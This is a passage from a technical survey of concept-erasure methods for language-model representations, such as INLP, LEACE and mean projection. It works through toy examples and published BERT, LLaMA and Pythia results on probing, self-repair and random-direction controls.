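The definition of linear guardedness has changed. *Null It Out* required that no linear classifier be more accurate than always guessing the most common label. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) replaced accuracy with the amount of information a given family of classifiers can extract, and *LEACE* extended this to any convex loss. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem in *LEACE* doesn't strictly cover it.

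Suppose that a representation is a single number. Three quarters of the nouns are at −1 and a quarter at 3, while three quarters of the verbs are at 1 and a quarter at −3. Both classes have mean 0, so the representation is linearly guarded. Yet a rule that labels negative numbers "noun" and positive numbers "verb" is right 75 percent of the time. Training with a convex loss would not find this rule, because the words far on the wrong side would add more to the loss than the other words would subtract. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) shows that equal class means also don't fix a common ranking measure, the probability that a score places a random member of one class above a random member of the other, at one half.

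The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole, not to its parts. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies from several professions, where a classifier that can't predict gender over all the biographies may still predict it among the nurses. They therefore adapted INLP to train each round's classifier on a single randomly chosen profession. The mean-based methods can do something similar by equalising the class means within each group, though this deletes more directions.

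Classes with equal means can still differ in other ways, such as how widely they spread. *MANCE* (2026) reports that a nonlinear probe can use differences in spread, which LEACE leaves in place.

### LEACE

Any edit that deletes the covariance directions prevents linear probes from recovering the property, so the researcher can choose the edit that does the least damage to everything else. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) measures damage by the mean squared change to the representation and minimizes it with a single formula.

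The example is small enough to find this edit by hand. The matrix must send (1, 0) to zero, so the edited point can depend only on x₂. It has the form (a·x₂, b·x₂) for some numbers a and b. The mean squared change is the average of (a·x₂ − x₁)² plus the average of (b·x₂ − x₂)². With variances of 2 and a covariance of 1, this is

2a² − 2a + 2 + 2(b − 1)².

The mean squared change is smallest at a = 1/2 and b = 1, where it is 1.5, so LEACE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂). Mean projection corresponds to a = 0 and b = 1, with a mean squared change of 2.

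Both edits delete x₁, which contains the difference between the classes. Mean projection replaces it with 0 for every word, while LEACE replaces it with x₂/2, the best linear guess of x₁ from x₂. This is a better guess than 0 because x₁ and x₂ are correlated. Using x₂/2 restores no linear information about the class, since x₂ has the same mean in both classes.

This is why the best edit is an oblique projection. Both methods move points horizontally, along (1, 0). Mean projection moves them to the vertical line x₁ = 0, which is at right angles to the move. LEACE moves them to the slanted line x₁ = x₂/2, which runs closer to the points. The point (1, 2), for example, stays where it is under LEACE but moves to (0, 2) under mean projection. The theorem fixes only the directions to delete, so we can choose which surface to project onto, and the surface at right angles to those directions is usually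 not the best one. An orthogonal projection moves each point as little as possible only once the surface is given.

In more dimensions the LEACE formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

Here W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X. Multiplying by W rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and different directions are uncorrelated. W⁺ reverses the rescaling. (It is a pseudoinverse, which works even if some directions have no variance.) P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions of W·Σ_XZ, the ones that covary with the labels after whitening. The formula works in five steps:

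1. Subtract the overall mean from x.
2. Whiten the result.
3. Keep only the part that lies in the directions that covary with the labels.
4. Undo the whitening.
5. Subtract what is left from the original x.

Whitening matters because it removes the correlations between directions. In whitened data, no direction helps to predict another, so nothing can replace the deleted part and the orthogonal projection is the best choice. Undoing the whitening turns it into an oblique one. For the example, the numbers are

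W ≈ [[0.789, −0.211], [−0.211, 0.789]] and W⁺ ≈ [[1.366, 0.366], [0.366, 1.366]].

After whitening and scaling to length 1, the direction (1, 0) becomes (0.966, −0.259), and P projects onto it. The product W⁺PW is [[1, −0.5], [0, 0]], so LEACE subtracts (x₁ − x₂/2, 0), which leaves (x₂/2, x₂), as before.

Mean squared change is one measure of damage, but a researcher might care more about some directions than others. *LEACE* proves that its edit is the best under every weighting of the directions. Each number in the edited vector is the best approximation to the original number from information that does not covary with the labels, and weighting that number more heavily does not change its best approximation. The result also holds when the measure counts only one weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. So if a later part of the model computes a score as such a sum, no linear edit that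 guards the property changes that score less on average than LEACE does.

An oblique projection can make a vector longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the example, LEACE sends (0, 1) to (0.5, 1). When *LEACE* applied the edit at every layer of a language model, the vectors at certain layers of some models grew until the computation broke down. *LEACE* fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the SAL matrix in the proportion that keeps the total variance from growing. The mixture still satisfies P·Σ_XZ = 0, so the guarantee holds.

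If the true labels are available when the edit is applied, an even smaller change is possible. EleutherAI describes this variant, oracle LEACE, which subtracts the mean of a word's own class and adds the overall mean. In the example, it moves every noun by (−1, 0) and every verb by (1, 0), a mean squared change of 1. Because the edit depends on each word's label, it works only on labelled text.

| Edit | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Best linear probe afterwards (%) |
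|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 0 | 92 |
| INLP, one round | ((x₁ + 2x₂)/5, 2(x₁ + 2x₂)/5) | 1.2 | 61 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | 50 |
| Mean projection, SAL or R-LACE | (0, x₂) | 2 | 50 |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | 50 |

### Directions, speed and data

INLP removes more directions than mean projection or LEACE, and the gap grows with the number of labels. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' rerun of the BERT experiments, INLP used 240 projections for the 12 coarse parts of speech and 779 for the 41 dependency labels, while mean projection and LEACE used one per label. *LEACE* reports a similar gap for 18 parts of speech. LEACE deleted 17 directions, while twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 and a probe could still beat guessing.

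INLP's additional projections may be little better than random ones. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that INLP took 10 to 15 projections to remove gender from GloVe vectors, while mean projection took one. INLP did better on some other tests, such as how well distances between vectors matched human judgements of word similarity. But adding random projections after mean projection produced the same improvements, so they did not come from removing gender.

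The repeated training also makes INLP slow. Shao and colleagues timed it against SAL on the same processor. INLP took 50 seconds on GloVe vectors and 100 minutes on a dataset of tweets, while SAL took 0.03 and 0.37 seconds, respectively. LEACE takes more computation than averaging because it needs the full covariance matrix of the representations, which has 768 × 768 entries for BERT, and the matrix's square root. It still ran about a hundred times faster than the alternatives in the biography experiment below. It can also update its statistics as the data comes in, so the researcher never has to store all the representations.

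SAL also worked with fewer labels. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, the property was whether a tweet's author wrote in African American or Standard American English, and the main task was to judge the tweet's sentiment. With labels for all 100,000 training tweets, a sentiment classifier retrained after removal with either SAL or INLP scored 76 percent, the same as before. With labels for only 5,000 tweets, it still scored 76 percent after SAL but 57 percent after INLP. Dialect and sentiment were unrelated in this version of the data, so losing the dialect cannot explain the drop.

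### Outliers

A few extreme points can shift a mean, a problem that INLP's classifiers largely avoid. Suppose the example has 1,000 nouns and one of them is at (1, 1000). The nouns' mean moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1), so mean projection removes the direction (2, 1) instead of (2, 0). After the projection, the other 999 nouns average about (0.2, −0.4) and the verbs (−0.2, 0.4), and a linear rule can still classify 67 percent of the ordinary words correctly.

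This is consistent with the theorem, because the class means are equal when the outlier is included. If a probe is trained on all the data with a convex loss, misclassifying the outlier adds so much loss that a constant prediction is best. But a probe trained without the outlier would find the difference that remains between the classes. LEACE has the same weakness, since it equalises the same means. It also estimates variances, which the outlier distorts more easily because its distance is squared.

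Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing the mean with the Tukey median, a version of the median for many dimensions. It is the point chosen so that even the most uneven flat cut through it leaves as many points as possible on the smaller side. They prove that after the corresponding projection, a linear classifier must misclassify a minimum number of points that depends on the size of the classes. For n points in d dimensions, this minimum is about n/(d + 1), or only about one point in 769 for BERT's 768 dimensions. Computing a Tukey median in that many dimensions also takes a lot of computation, and they recommend the ordinary mean in practice. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest removing outliers before computing the means.

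### Gender in BERT biographies

The best-known direct comparison of INLP and R-LACE uses a collection of short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and profession. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues ran the biographies through BERT and took the final-layer vector of the special token at the start of each text. They reduced each vector from 768 numbers to 300, removed gender with one of the two methods, and measured how accurately a linear classifier could still recover gender. They did this for BERT as Google released it and for a version they had trained further to predict professions.

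| Edit | Directions deleted | Gender recovered, original BERT (%) | Gender recovered, further-trained BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32 | 96.89 |
| INLP | 1 | 98.98 | 93.52 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.21 | 53.04 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.48 | 54.59 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.77 | 54.33 |
| Always guessing the commoner gender | – | 53.52 | 53.52 |

Removing one direction with INLP had almost no effect on accuracy, and removing a hundred reduced it to chance. R-LACE reduced accuracy to chance, or within about a point of it, by removing a single direction.

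*LEACE* repeated the comparison on the original BERT and also measured the size of each edit, as the mean squared distance between the original and edited vectors. It varied the number of directions for INLP and R-LACE from 1 to 100, while LEACE always deleted one. Only LEACE brought accuracy down to chance level with a small edit. R-LACE came close, and INLP did not. This agrees with the theorem, since gender has two values in this dataset and so only one direction needs to be deleted.

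*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports a similar result for a property with more values, the language of a text, which it removed from the representations of models that match texts with images. LEACE deleted 12 directions and reduced a language classifier's accuracy from at least 99 percent to chance. After INLP deleted 128 directions, the classifier still scored between 37 and 50 percent.

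### Choosing between mean projection and LEACE

Mean projection, SAL and LEACE delete the same directions and differ only in where they put the points afterwards. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) show that this difference does not affect the predictions of a new linear classifier trained on the edited representations without a penalty on large weights. The edited vectors contain the same linear information, and the new classifier can adapt to its arrangement.

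The difference does matter in amnesic probing, because the rest of the model stays frozen. Suppose a later part of the model in the example uses the score s = x₁. After mean projection the score is 0 for every word. After LEACE it is x₂/2, which preserves the part of the score that x₂ can predict. A researcher who used mean projection would see a larger change in the model's output and might attribute all of it to part of speech.

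SPLICE, a method from Holstege and colleagues, deletes the same directions as LEACE but also keeps the covariance between the representation and a second label that the researcher wants to protect. If that label covaries with the example's representation along (1, 1), SPLICE must leave (1, 1) unchanged, so it maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). The mean squared change is 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE, so protecting the second label requires a larger edit. The researcher also has to know in advance which information to protect, and this is often unclear when the behaviour under test is predicting words in general.

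LEACE is the better default for measuring how much a model depends on a property, because it is the only one of the three methods that minimises the change to the frozen layers' input. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection, which takes less compute, and adding LEACE if the control experiments raise doubts. But for a single layer of a model the size of BERT, LEACE takes little extra compute.

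## Checking that the property is gone

After a removal, researchers usually check the result by training a new linear probe on the edited vectors and seeing whether it beats guessing. INLP stops only when such a probe fails, and LEACE is designed so that none can succeed, so the check mostly confirms that the edit works on new text. Even if the probe fails, the model may still have access to the property. *Inference Dynamics* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers, gives reasons why a visual cue that a linear probe can hardly detect may still affect a decision. The representation may encode the cue's effects nonlinearly, other units may carry them, or later computation may already have absorbed them.

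### What a failed linear probe leaves open

Checking that a property is gone requires training a new probe on the edited vectors. If an edit divides one number in every vector by ten, the old probe gets worse, but a new probe can multiply its weight for that number by ten and do as well as before. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows that a new probe can do this after any invertible linear edit. In its experiments, new probes averaged 89.3 percent accuracy both before and after an edit of this kind. For LEACE and INLP, it used separate examples to fit the edit, train the new probe and test that probe, and it interprets a failed probe as reduced linear access to the information, not as its absence.

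Information about a property can remain after LEACE, as a small example shows. Let the nouns be at (1, 2) and (1, −2) and the verbs at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with all four points equally common. Since x₁ and x₂ don't covary, LEACE sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂). Both classes now average (0, 0), so the representation is linearly guarded. But x₂ is 2 or −2 for every noun and 1 or −1 for every verb, so its absolute value still gives the part of speech without error. A later layer can compute that value with two ReLU units, as max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₂).

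Real representations contain traces like this. *MANCE* tested 13 language models on three properties (whether a text is sycophantic, whether it is safe, and the gender of the person in a biography), 39 combinations in all. After LEACE, a small nonlinear probe still beat the best constant guess by 18.6 points on average, and the probe fell to chance in only 5 of the 39.

Which probe finds the most depends on the data. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its erasure method with three kinds of nonlinear probe, each trained from scratch. On one dataset of tweets, where guessing gives 50.1 percent, a neural network scored 52.9 and a probe that copies the labels of the nearest vectors scored 57.3. On another dataset, the neural network scored the higher of the two. Testing with only the neural network would have made the removal on the first dataset look more thorough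 than it was.

Linear guardedness covers only the dataset as a whole, so *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also trains separate probes within each class of the main task. On the biographies, most of the erasure methods it compared passed the ordinary linear check but left gender easy to predict within classes.

### Validation probes

Canby and colleagues check a removal with validation probes, which they train only on unedited vectors and then apply to the edited ones. They study subject-verb agreement in BERT, using sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". They edit the vector at the blank, and the edit should erase the grammatical number of "boy" and preserve that of "keys".

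On ordinary vectors, the validation probes identify the subject's number with 99.4 percent accuracy and the other noun's number with 88.4 percent. The two numbers tend to agree in real text, so a probe for one could have relied on the other. To prevent this, Canby and colleagues trained the probes on a subset of sentences in which the two numbers are independent.

For a removal, completeness compares the validation probe's probabilities P for the k possible values with a uniform distribution U:

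completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) · δ(P, U).

Here δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the probe gives singular 0.9 and plural 0.1 after the removal, the distance from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the probe gives both values 0.5, completeness is 1.

Selectivity compares the probe's probabilities for the other property before and after the edit:

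selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before)/m,

where m is the largest distance possible from P_before. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the distance is 0.2, m is 0.8 and selectivity is 0.75.

Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the two scores reliability:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low whenever either score is low. An edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but completeness close to 0, so its reliability is also close to 0.

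Besides INLP and R-LACE, they tested counterfactual edits, which try to change the property's value, for example from singular to plural. For these edits, completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value. AlterRep, a linear edit, trains the same classifiers as INLP but then pushes each vector to the other side of their boundaries. FGSM, a nonlinear edit, changes each vector in the direction that moves a neural-network probe towards the new value. The scores are for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

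| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removal, 8 directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Removal, 33 directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Before any edit, BERT preferred the correct verb form in 98.62 percent of sentences. AlterRep eliminated nearly all of that accuracy at most settings, as expected of an edit that swaps grammatical number if BERT uses it. The two removal methods were the least reliable at nearly every layer, and their effect on accuracy had the least clear relation to their reliability.

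Canby and colleagues blame removal itself more than these two methods. Removing number from "boy" corresponds to no real sentence, because every English noun has number, whereas changing it from singular to plural corresponds to the sentence with "boys". An erased vector may therefore be unlike anything the validation probes or the later layers of BERT have processed.

This objection is serious, but the scores aren't enough to establish it. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE or mean projection, and INLP and R-LACE were most reliable with 8 and 33 directions deleted, respectively, although deleting one is enough to guard a two-valued property against linear probes. Better removal methods might score higher. INLP and R-LACE also had higher completeness under linear validation probes than under the nonlinear probes used for the table, which suggests that some of the shortfall comes from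 nonlinear traces of the property.

Completeness measures how undecided a particular probe becomes, which is not the same as how much information survives. If an edit sent every vector to the same point, no information about number could remain, yet the validation probe might assign that point a 95 percent probability of being singular, and completeness would be only 0.1.

Canby and colleagues defend their choice by pointing out that the rest of BERT is frozen too, so it can't adapt to erased vectors the way a probe trained on them can. A new probe is the right test for someone who wants to hide gender from classifiers trained later, but they think a validation probe is a better stand-in for the frozen model.

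Amnesic probing needs both a new probe, which tests whether the information is still there, and a validation probe, which indicates how the frozen layers may respond to what is left. Suppose BERT treated every erased vector as singular. It would still get the singular sentences right, which make up 69.8 percent of the test set, and get nearly all the plural ones wrong. An accuracy of about 70 percent would then mean that the edit had imposed a default number, but a researcher could easily misread it as evidence that BERT depends only weakly on number.

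### When later layers rebuild the property

A probe on the edited layer can't detect whether a later layer makes the property linearly decodable again. Suppose that in the noun-and-verb example, the next layer outputs (x₁, |x₂|). After LEACE removes all the linear information at the first layer, the next layer maps the nouns to (0, 2) and the verbs to (0, 1), and a linear probe separates them perfectly.

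Elazar and colleagues tested for this in BERT. They removed a property at one layer with INLP, ran the remaining layers, and trained a new probe at each of them. They left out dependency labels and fine part of speech because removing those properties deletes too many directions.

When the word was visible, later layers easily recovered coarse part of speech after it was removed in one of the first seven layers. Later probes scored only 5.72 to 12.69 points below probes on the unedited model, compared with 16.57 to 46.39 points below after a removal in the upper layers. Recovery was probably easy because the vector still identified the word, and later layers could derive the part of speech from that, for example that "the" is a determiner.

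When the word was hidden, the pattern reversed, and part of speech was harder to recover after early removals. After a removal at layer 2, probes at the later layers scored between 32.7 and 42.1 percent, compared with 31.76 percent for always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues do not settle on an explanation. INLP's many deletions may have damaged BERT's ability to infer the missing word's part of speech from context. If so, the low scores partly reflect general damage.

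A probe may again be able to predict an erased property within one block of layers. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent after the first block. A new linear probe's R², the share of the variation it explains, fell from 0.903 to practically 0. After the second block's attention step, in which each vector takes in information from the others, R² was 0.909, compared with 0.912 without the erasure. The study doesn't claim that the model rebuilt the erased representation. The model may have formed a different one from which a probe can predict the same quantity.

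For amnesic probing, recovery mostly makes null results less conclusive. If predictions hardly change after an early removal, the later layers may have rebuilt the property and used it as usual. If predictions do change, the change is smaller than it would have been without recovery.

### Removing the property at every layer

Concept scrubbing, the layer-by-layer procedure from *LEACE*, removes the property again each time it reappears in linear form. The researcher fits and applies an edit at each layer in order, starting at the first, and then uses all the stored edits in a single run on new text. Storing the vectors passed between layers avoids repeated computation but took up to 500 gigabytes in the experiments in *LEACE*. If the researcher recomputes them instead, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

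The noun-and-verb example shows what goes wrong if the researcher fits all the edits to the unedited model. Without an edit at the first layer, the second layer puts the nouns at (1, 2) and the verbs at (−1, 1), so LEACE fitted there removes the difference between them, (2, 1). With the first layer's edit in place, the nouns are at (0, 2) and the verbs at (0, 1), and the difference is (0, 1). The second edit, fitted to the unedited vectors, moves them to (−0.2, 1.9) and (0.2, 1.1), where a linear probe still separates the classes perfectly. If the researcher instead fits the second edit after applying the first, it moves both classes to (0, 1.5).

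Scrubbing made every LLaMA and Pythia model in *LEACE* worse at predicting text, but it does not remove every way a model can use the property. It edits the vectors once per layer, and a layer has several steps. In many models, attention can turn a nonlinear trace of the property into a linear one, which the next step can use before the next edit. In the astronomy model, a single attention step restored nearly all the linear information, which suggests that this is a practical problem.

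### Self-repair

Removing something from a network can also change what other components contribute. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer of a language model increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied this on general text by disabling single attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer.

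In these models, the final vector is the sum of what all the components have written. This makes it possible to calculate how much each head adds directly to the logit of the correct next word, its direct effect. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, which brings the direct effect close to 0. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

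If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They found self-repair in many later layers of models of different sizes and families. It was usually partial and varied a great deal from one word to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

Self-repair happens partly because the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length before computing logits. Removing a head's contribution usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left grows. Suppose the correct word's logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and if the smaller divisor increases that by 2 percent, the logit becomes 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 percent of self-repair to this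 rescaling. Another part comes from a small set of neurons that normally counteract what earlier components have written, and that have less to counteract when a head is gone.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating units already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that turning the signal down releases this opposition rather than triggering a reaction to damage. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They then turned the signal in these neurons down in steps, to zero and on to its opposite. The contributions of 68 of 81 later units to the verdict changed linearly with the signal. Of these 68, 52 worked against the signal, most of them already in the intact model.

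Both accounts imply that the drop after a removal can understate how much the removed signal contributed. The same problem can also make backup components hard to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) disabled heads one at a time in the intact GPT-2 small, and eight known backup heads ranked near the bottom in importance. They ranked near the top when it first removed the three main heads they stand in for.

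These experiments disabled heads and neurons rather than removing properties, so they don't show how large the understatement is in amnesic probing. The rescaling should happen there too, because a projection usually shortens a vector and transformers rescale their vectors repeatedly. Compensation by other components is mainly a concern for edits at early and middle layers, because few components are left to compensate after an edit to the last layer.

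### Erasing nonlinear information

Some researchers have also tried to remove nonlinear traces. Kernel methods extend each vector with nonlinear functions of its numbers, such as squares and products, and remove the property linearly from the longer vector. (The kernel is a formula that avoids writing out the longer vectors.) In the noun-and-verb example, one of the added numbers would be x₂², which is 4 for nouns and 1 for verbs, so a linear method could find the difference.

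Each kernel covers only some nonlinear functions. *LEACE* cites two earlier studies in which edits fitted with one kernel did not protect well against others. It conjectures that no feasible edit can block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a vector could contain the property in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

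A second approach is to make the classes' whole distributions match, instead of only their means. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with LEOPARD, which searches for an orthogonal projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions. It minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the classes. For classes A and B this is

MMD² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B),

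where the similarity of two vectors shrinks with the distance between them. With the similarity function they use, it is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. Because LEOPARD does not match the means exactly, they get better results by applying a version of LEACE first.

They tested this combined method on BERT's representations of the biographies, where the task is to predict the person's profession. The erasure made these predictions much less accurate.

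| Representation | Gender, nonlinear probe (%) | Profession (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Chance | 53.5 | 33.5 |

By comparison, removing only the linear information with LEACE lowered the accuracy of a linear profession classifier from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. Some of LEOPARD's extra loss is unavoidable because gender and profession are correlated in the biographies. Some also occurs because LEOPARD uses only linear projections, which have to delete many dimensions to remove nonlinear information about gender.

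*MANCE* uses nonlinear edits meant to keep each vector close to those the model normally produces. It trains a neural-network probe and finds the direction that changes the probe's prediction fastest for each vector. It then keeps only the part of this direction along which nearby natural vectors also vary, and moves the vector by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. It repeats these steps for 60 rounds, training a new probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a projection that deletes the two directions in which the classes' spread differs most.

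The experiments covered the same 39 combinations of models and properties as before. Each property had a second one as a control, such as profession for gender. The table shows the results when a method could lower the control probe's accuracy by at most three points, and each row counts only the combinations in which the method stayed within that limit. Leakage is how far a new nonlinear probe scores above the best constant guess.

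| Method | Average leakage (points) | Combinations at chance |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| LEACE and the two-direction projection | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

Linear methods were enough to remove sycophancy, while gender was the hardest property to remove. With a limit of one point, MANCE++ reduced gender to chance in 3 of the 13 models, and with a limit of five points, it did so in 12. When the researchers dropped the restriction to natural directions, leakage rose to between 6 and 10 points. MANCE++ took about eight minutes on one of these problems, compared with four seconds for LEACE. *MANCE* also states that its results apply to particular probes and don't guarantee that the property is unrecoverable.

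### Whether the model could use what only a nonlinear probe finds

The later layers of a network are nonlinear, so they could in principle use a nonlinear trace of the property. *LEACE* states that if no probe in some family can beat a constant guess, the model can't use the property either, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear probes are a reasonable match when only a nearly linear final step remains, but a poor one when ten layers of BERT remain.

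But a probe can also be too expressive. It may learn a function that the frozen layers don't compute, and then the trace it finds makes no difference to the model. This difference between what a probe can decode and what the model uses is what motivated amnesic probing, and a stronger probe doesn't remove it.

Erasing a property until even a very strong probe can't recover it can defeat the purpose of the test. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a strong enough probe can infer the part of speech of a visible word from any information that identifies the word. To make such a probe fail, the edit has to remove much of the information that identifies the word, and BERT will then make poor predictions even if it doesn't use part of speech. Nonlinear erasure therefore makes a null result more convincing, because the model has fewer ways left to recover the property, but it makes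 a drop in performance less convincing, because the edit has probably removed more than the property.

Both methods can be combined by removing the linear information first, measuring the effect on the model's predictions, then removing the nonlinear remainder and measuring again. If the second edit changes the predictions no more than an unrelated edit of the same size, the model probably did not depend on the remainder. If it changes them more, the model may use the remainder, or the edit may have removed something correlated with it.

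Elazar and colleagues anticipated replacing INLP with nonlinear methods once good ones existed. A replacement must keep vectors at their original length because the model's frozen layers require it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* introduced a strong nonlinear eraser, but its output can have a different length, as *MANCE* points out. MANCE's edits keep the length, but its evaluation relies on probes and doesn't measure how the edits change a language model's predictions.

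## Separating lost information from general damage

When BERT predicts fewer words correctly after a property is removed, the cause may be the loss of that property or general damage from the edit. Elazar and colleagues try to tell the two apart with the random-direction and label-restoration controls. Both controls are useful, but each is misleading in some of the published BERT results.

### The random-direction control

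The control copies the real removal in everything except the choice of directions:

1. Count the directions, k, that the real removal deleted.
2. Draw k random vectors of the same length as the representation, 768 numbers for BERT.
3. Build the projection that deletes all k directions at once.
4. Apply it at the same layer and to the same words, and let the model finish its computation.
5. Compare the two drops in accuracy, or the two KL divergences.

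If the real removal clearly hurts the model more than the random removal, the removed directions matter more to the model than average directions do, and Elazar and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses the property. If the random removal does as much harm or more, they conclude there is no evidence of use. This is weaker than concluding that the model doesn't use the property, because a large enough random removal can match any effect.

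The removal and the random control should run through the same code. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of disabling the same attention heads in GPT-2 small, which differed only in where they intervened within the layer. The per-head effects of the two methods had a correlation of 0.06. If the random control is applied at a different point in the network from the removal, their effects could differ for reasons unrelated to the property.

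### Three properties, four removals

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the original INLP test for dependency labels, fine part of speech and coarse part of speech, then ran it with mean projection and LEACE. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicts correctly when the word is visible and the edit is at the last layer. Without any edit, BERT predicts 94.12% of words correctly.

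| Edit | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.05 | 12.31 | 61.92 |
| – same number of random directions | 12.31 | 56.47 | 89.65 |
| INLP, repeat | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| – same number of random directions | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| – same number of random directions | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
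| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| – same number of random directions | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

BERT loses 87 points when the original INLP removes dependency labels and 7 points when LEACE removes them. In the repeat, a new linear probe for dependency labels scored 9.7 percent after INLP and 14.3 percent after either mean projection or LEACE, close to the 11.4 percent from always guessing the most common label. Since all three methods removed almost everything a linear probe could use to predict the labels, most of INLP's additional damage must come from other information that it deleted.

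The ranking of the properties also changes. With the original INLP, removing dependency labels does the most damage. With LEACE, removing fine part of speech causes a drop of 23 points, compared with 7 for dependency labels and 4 for coarse part of speech. Some fine tags nearly identify a word, which may explain part of the 23-point drop.

Mean projection and LEACE both reduce accuracy much more than their random controls, but by different amounts. For dependency labels, accuracy falls 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE. The two methods delete the same directions, so about half of the larger drop must come from where mean projection places the representations afterwards. The random control can't detect this effect, because accuracy under it stays near 94 percent for both methods.

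*LEACE* reports a more extreme case from removing part of speech at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, while deleting a random subspace of the same rank left it at 0.69. Both removals therefore pass the control easily. But SAL's loss is above the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies, so SAL must have destroyed more than part of speech. Even LEACE destroyed more than part of speech in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, where its loss rose to 3.57, against 2.66 for the frequency predictor and 0.66 for random erasure.

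### How much a random deletion removes

By Pythagoras, the squared length of a 768-dimensional vector is the sum of the squares of its components along any 768 directions at right angles to each other. A random direction has no tendency to line up with a particular vector, so it accounts for 1/768 of that sum on average. Deleting k random directions at right angles therefore removes k/768 of the squared length on average, which is about 1.6 percent for 12 directions and 96 percent for 738.

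The random controls in the two studies trace how BERT's accuracy falls as the deletion grows.

| Random directions deleted | Squared length removed (%) | Words predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 | 94.05 |
| 45 | 5.9 | 93.85 |
| 240 | 31 | 90.21 |
| 264 | 34 | 89.65 |
| 585 | 76 | 56.47 |
| 738 | 96 | 12.31 |
| 765 | 99.6 | 4.86 |
| 779 | 100 | 4.67 |

BERT's accuracy drops by only four or five points when it loses a third of the squared length, but collapses when it loses more. So the random control is very easy to beat for small k and very hard to beat for large k.

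In the last row, the control deleted 779 random directions from a space that has only 768, so every vector became zero. BERT's last step then predicted the same word at every position, and the 4.67 percent is probably that word's share of the test text. The studies don't state this explicitly, but other results fit it. With the word hidden, the original study deleted 820 random directions for dependency labels and the repeat deleted 900 for fine part of speech, and accuracy was exactly 4.67 percent in both cases.

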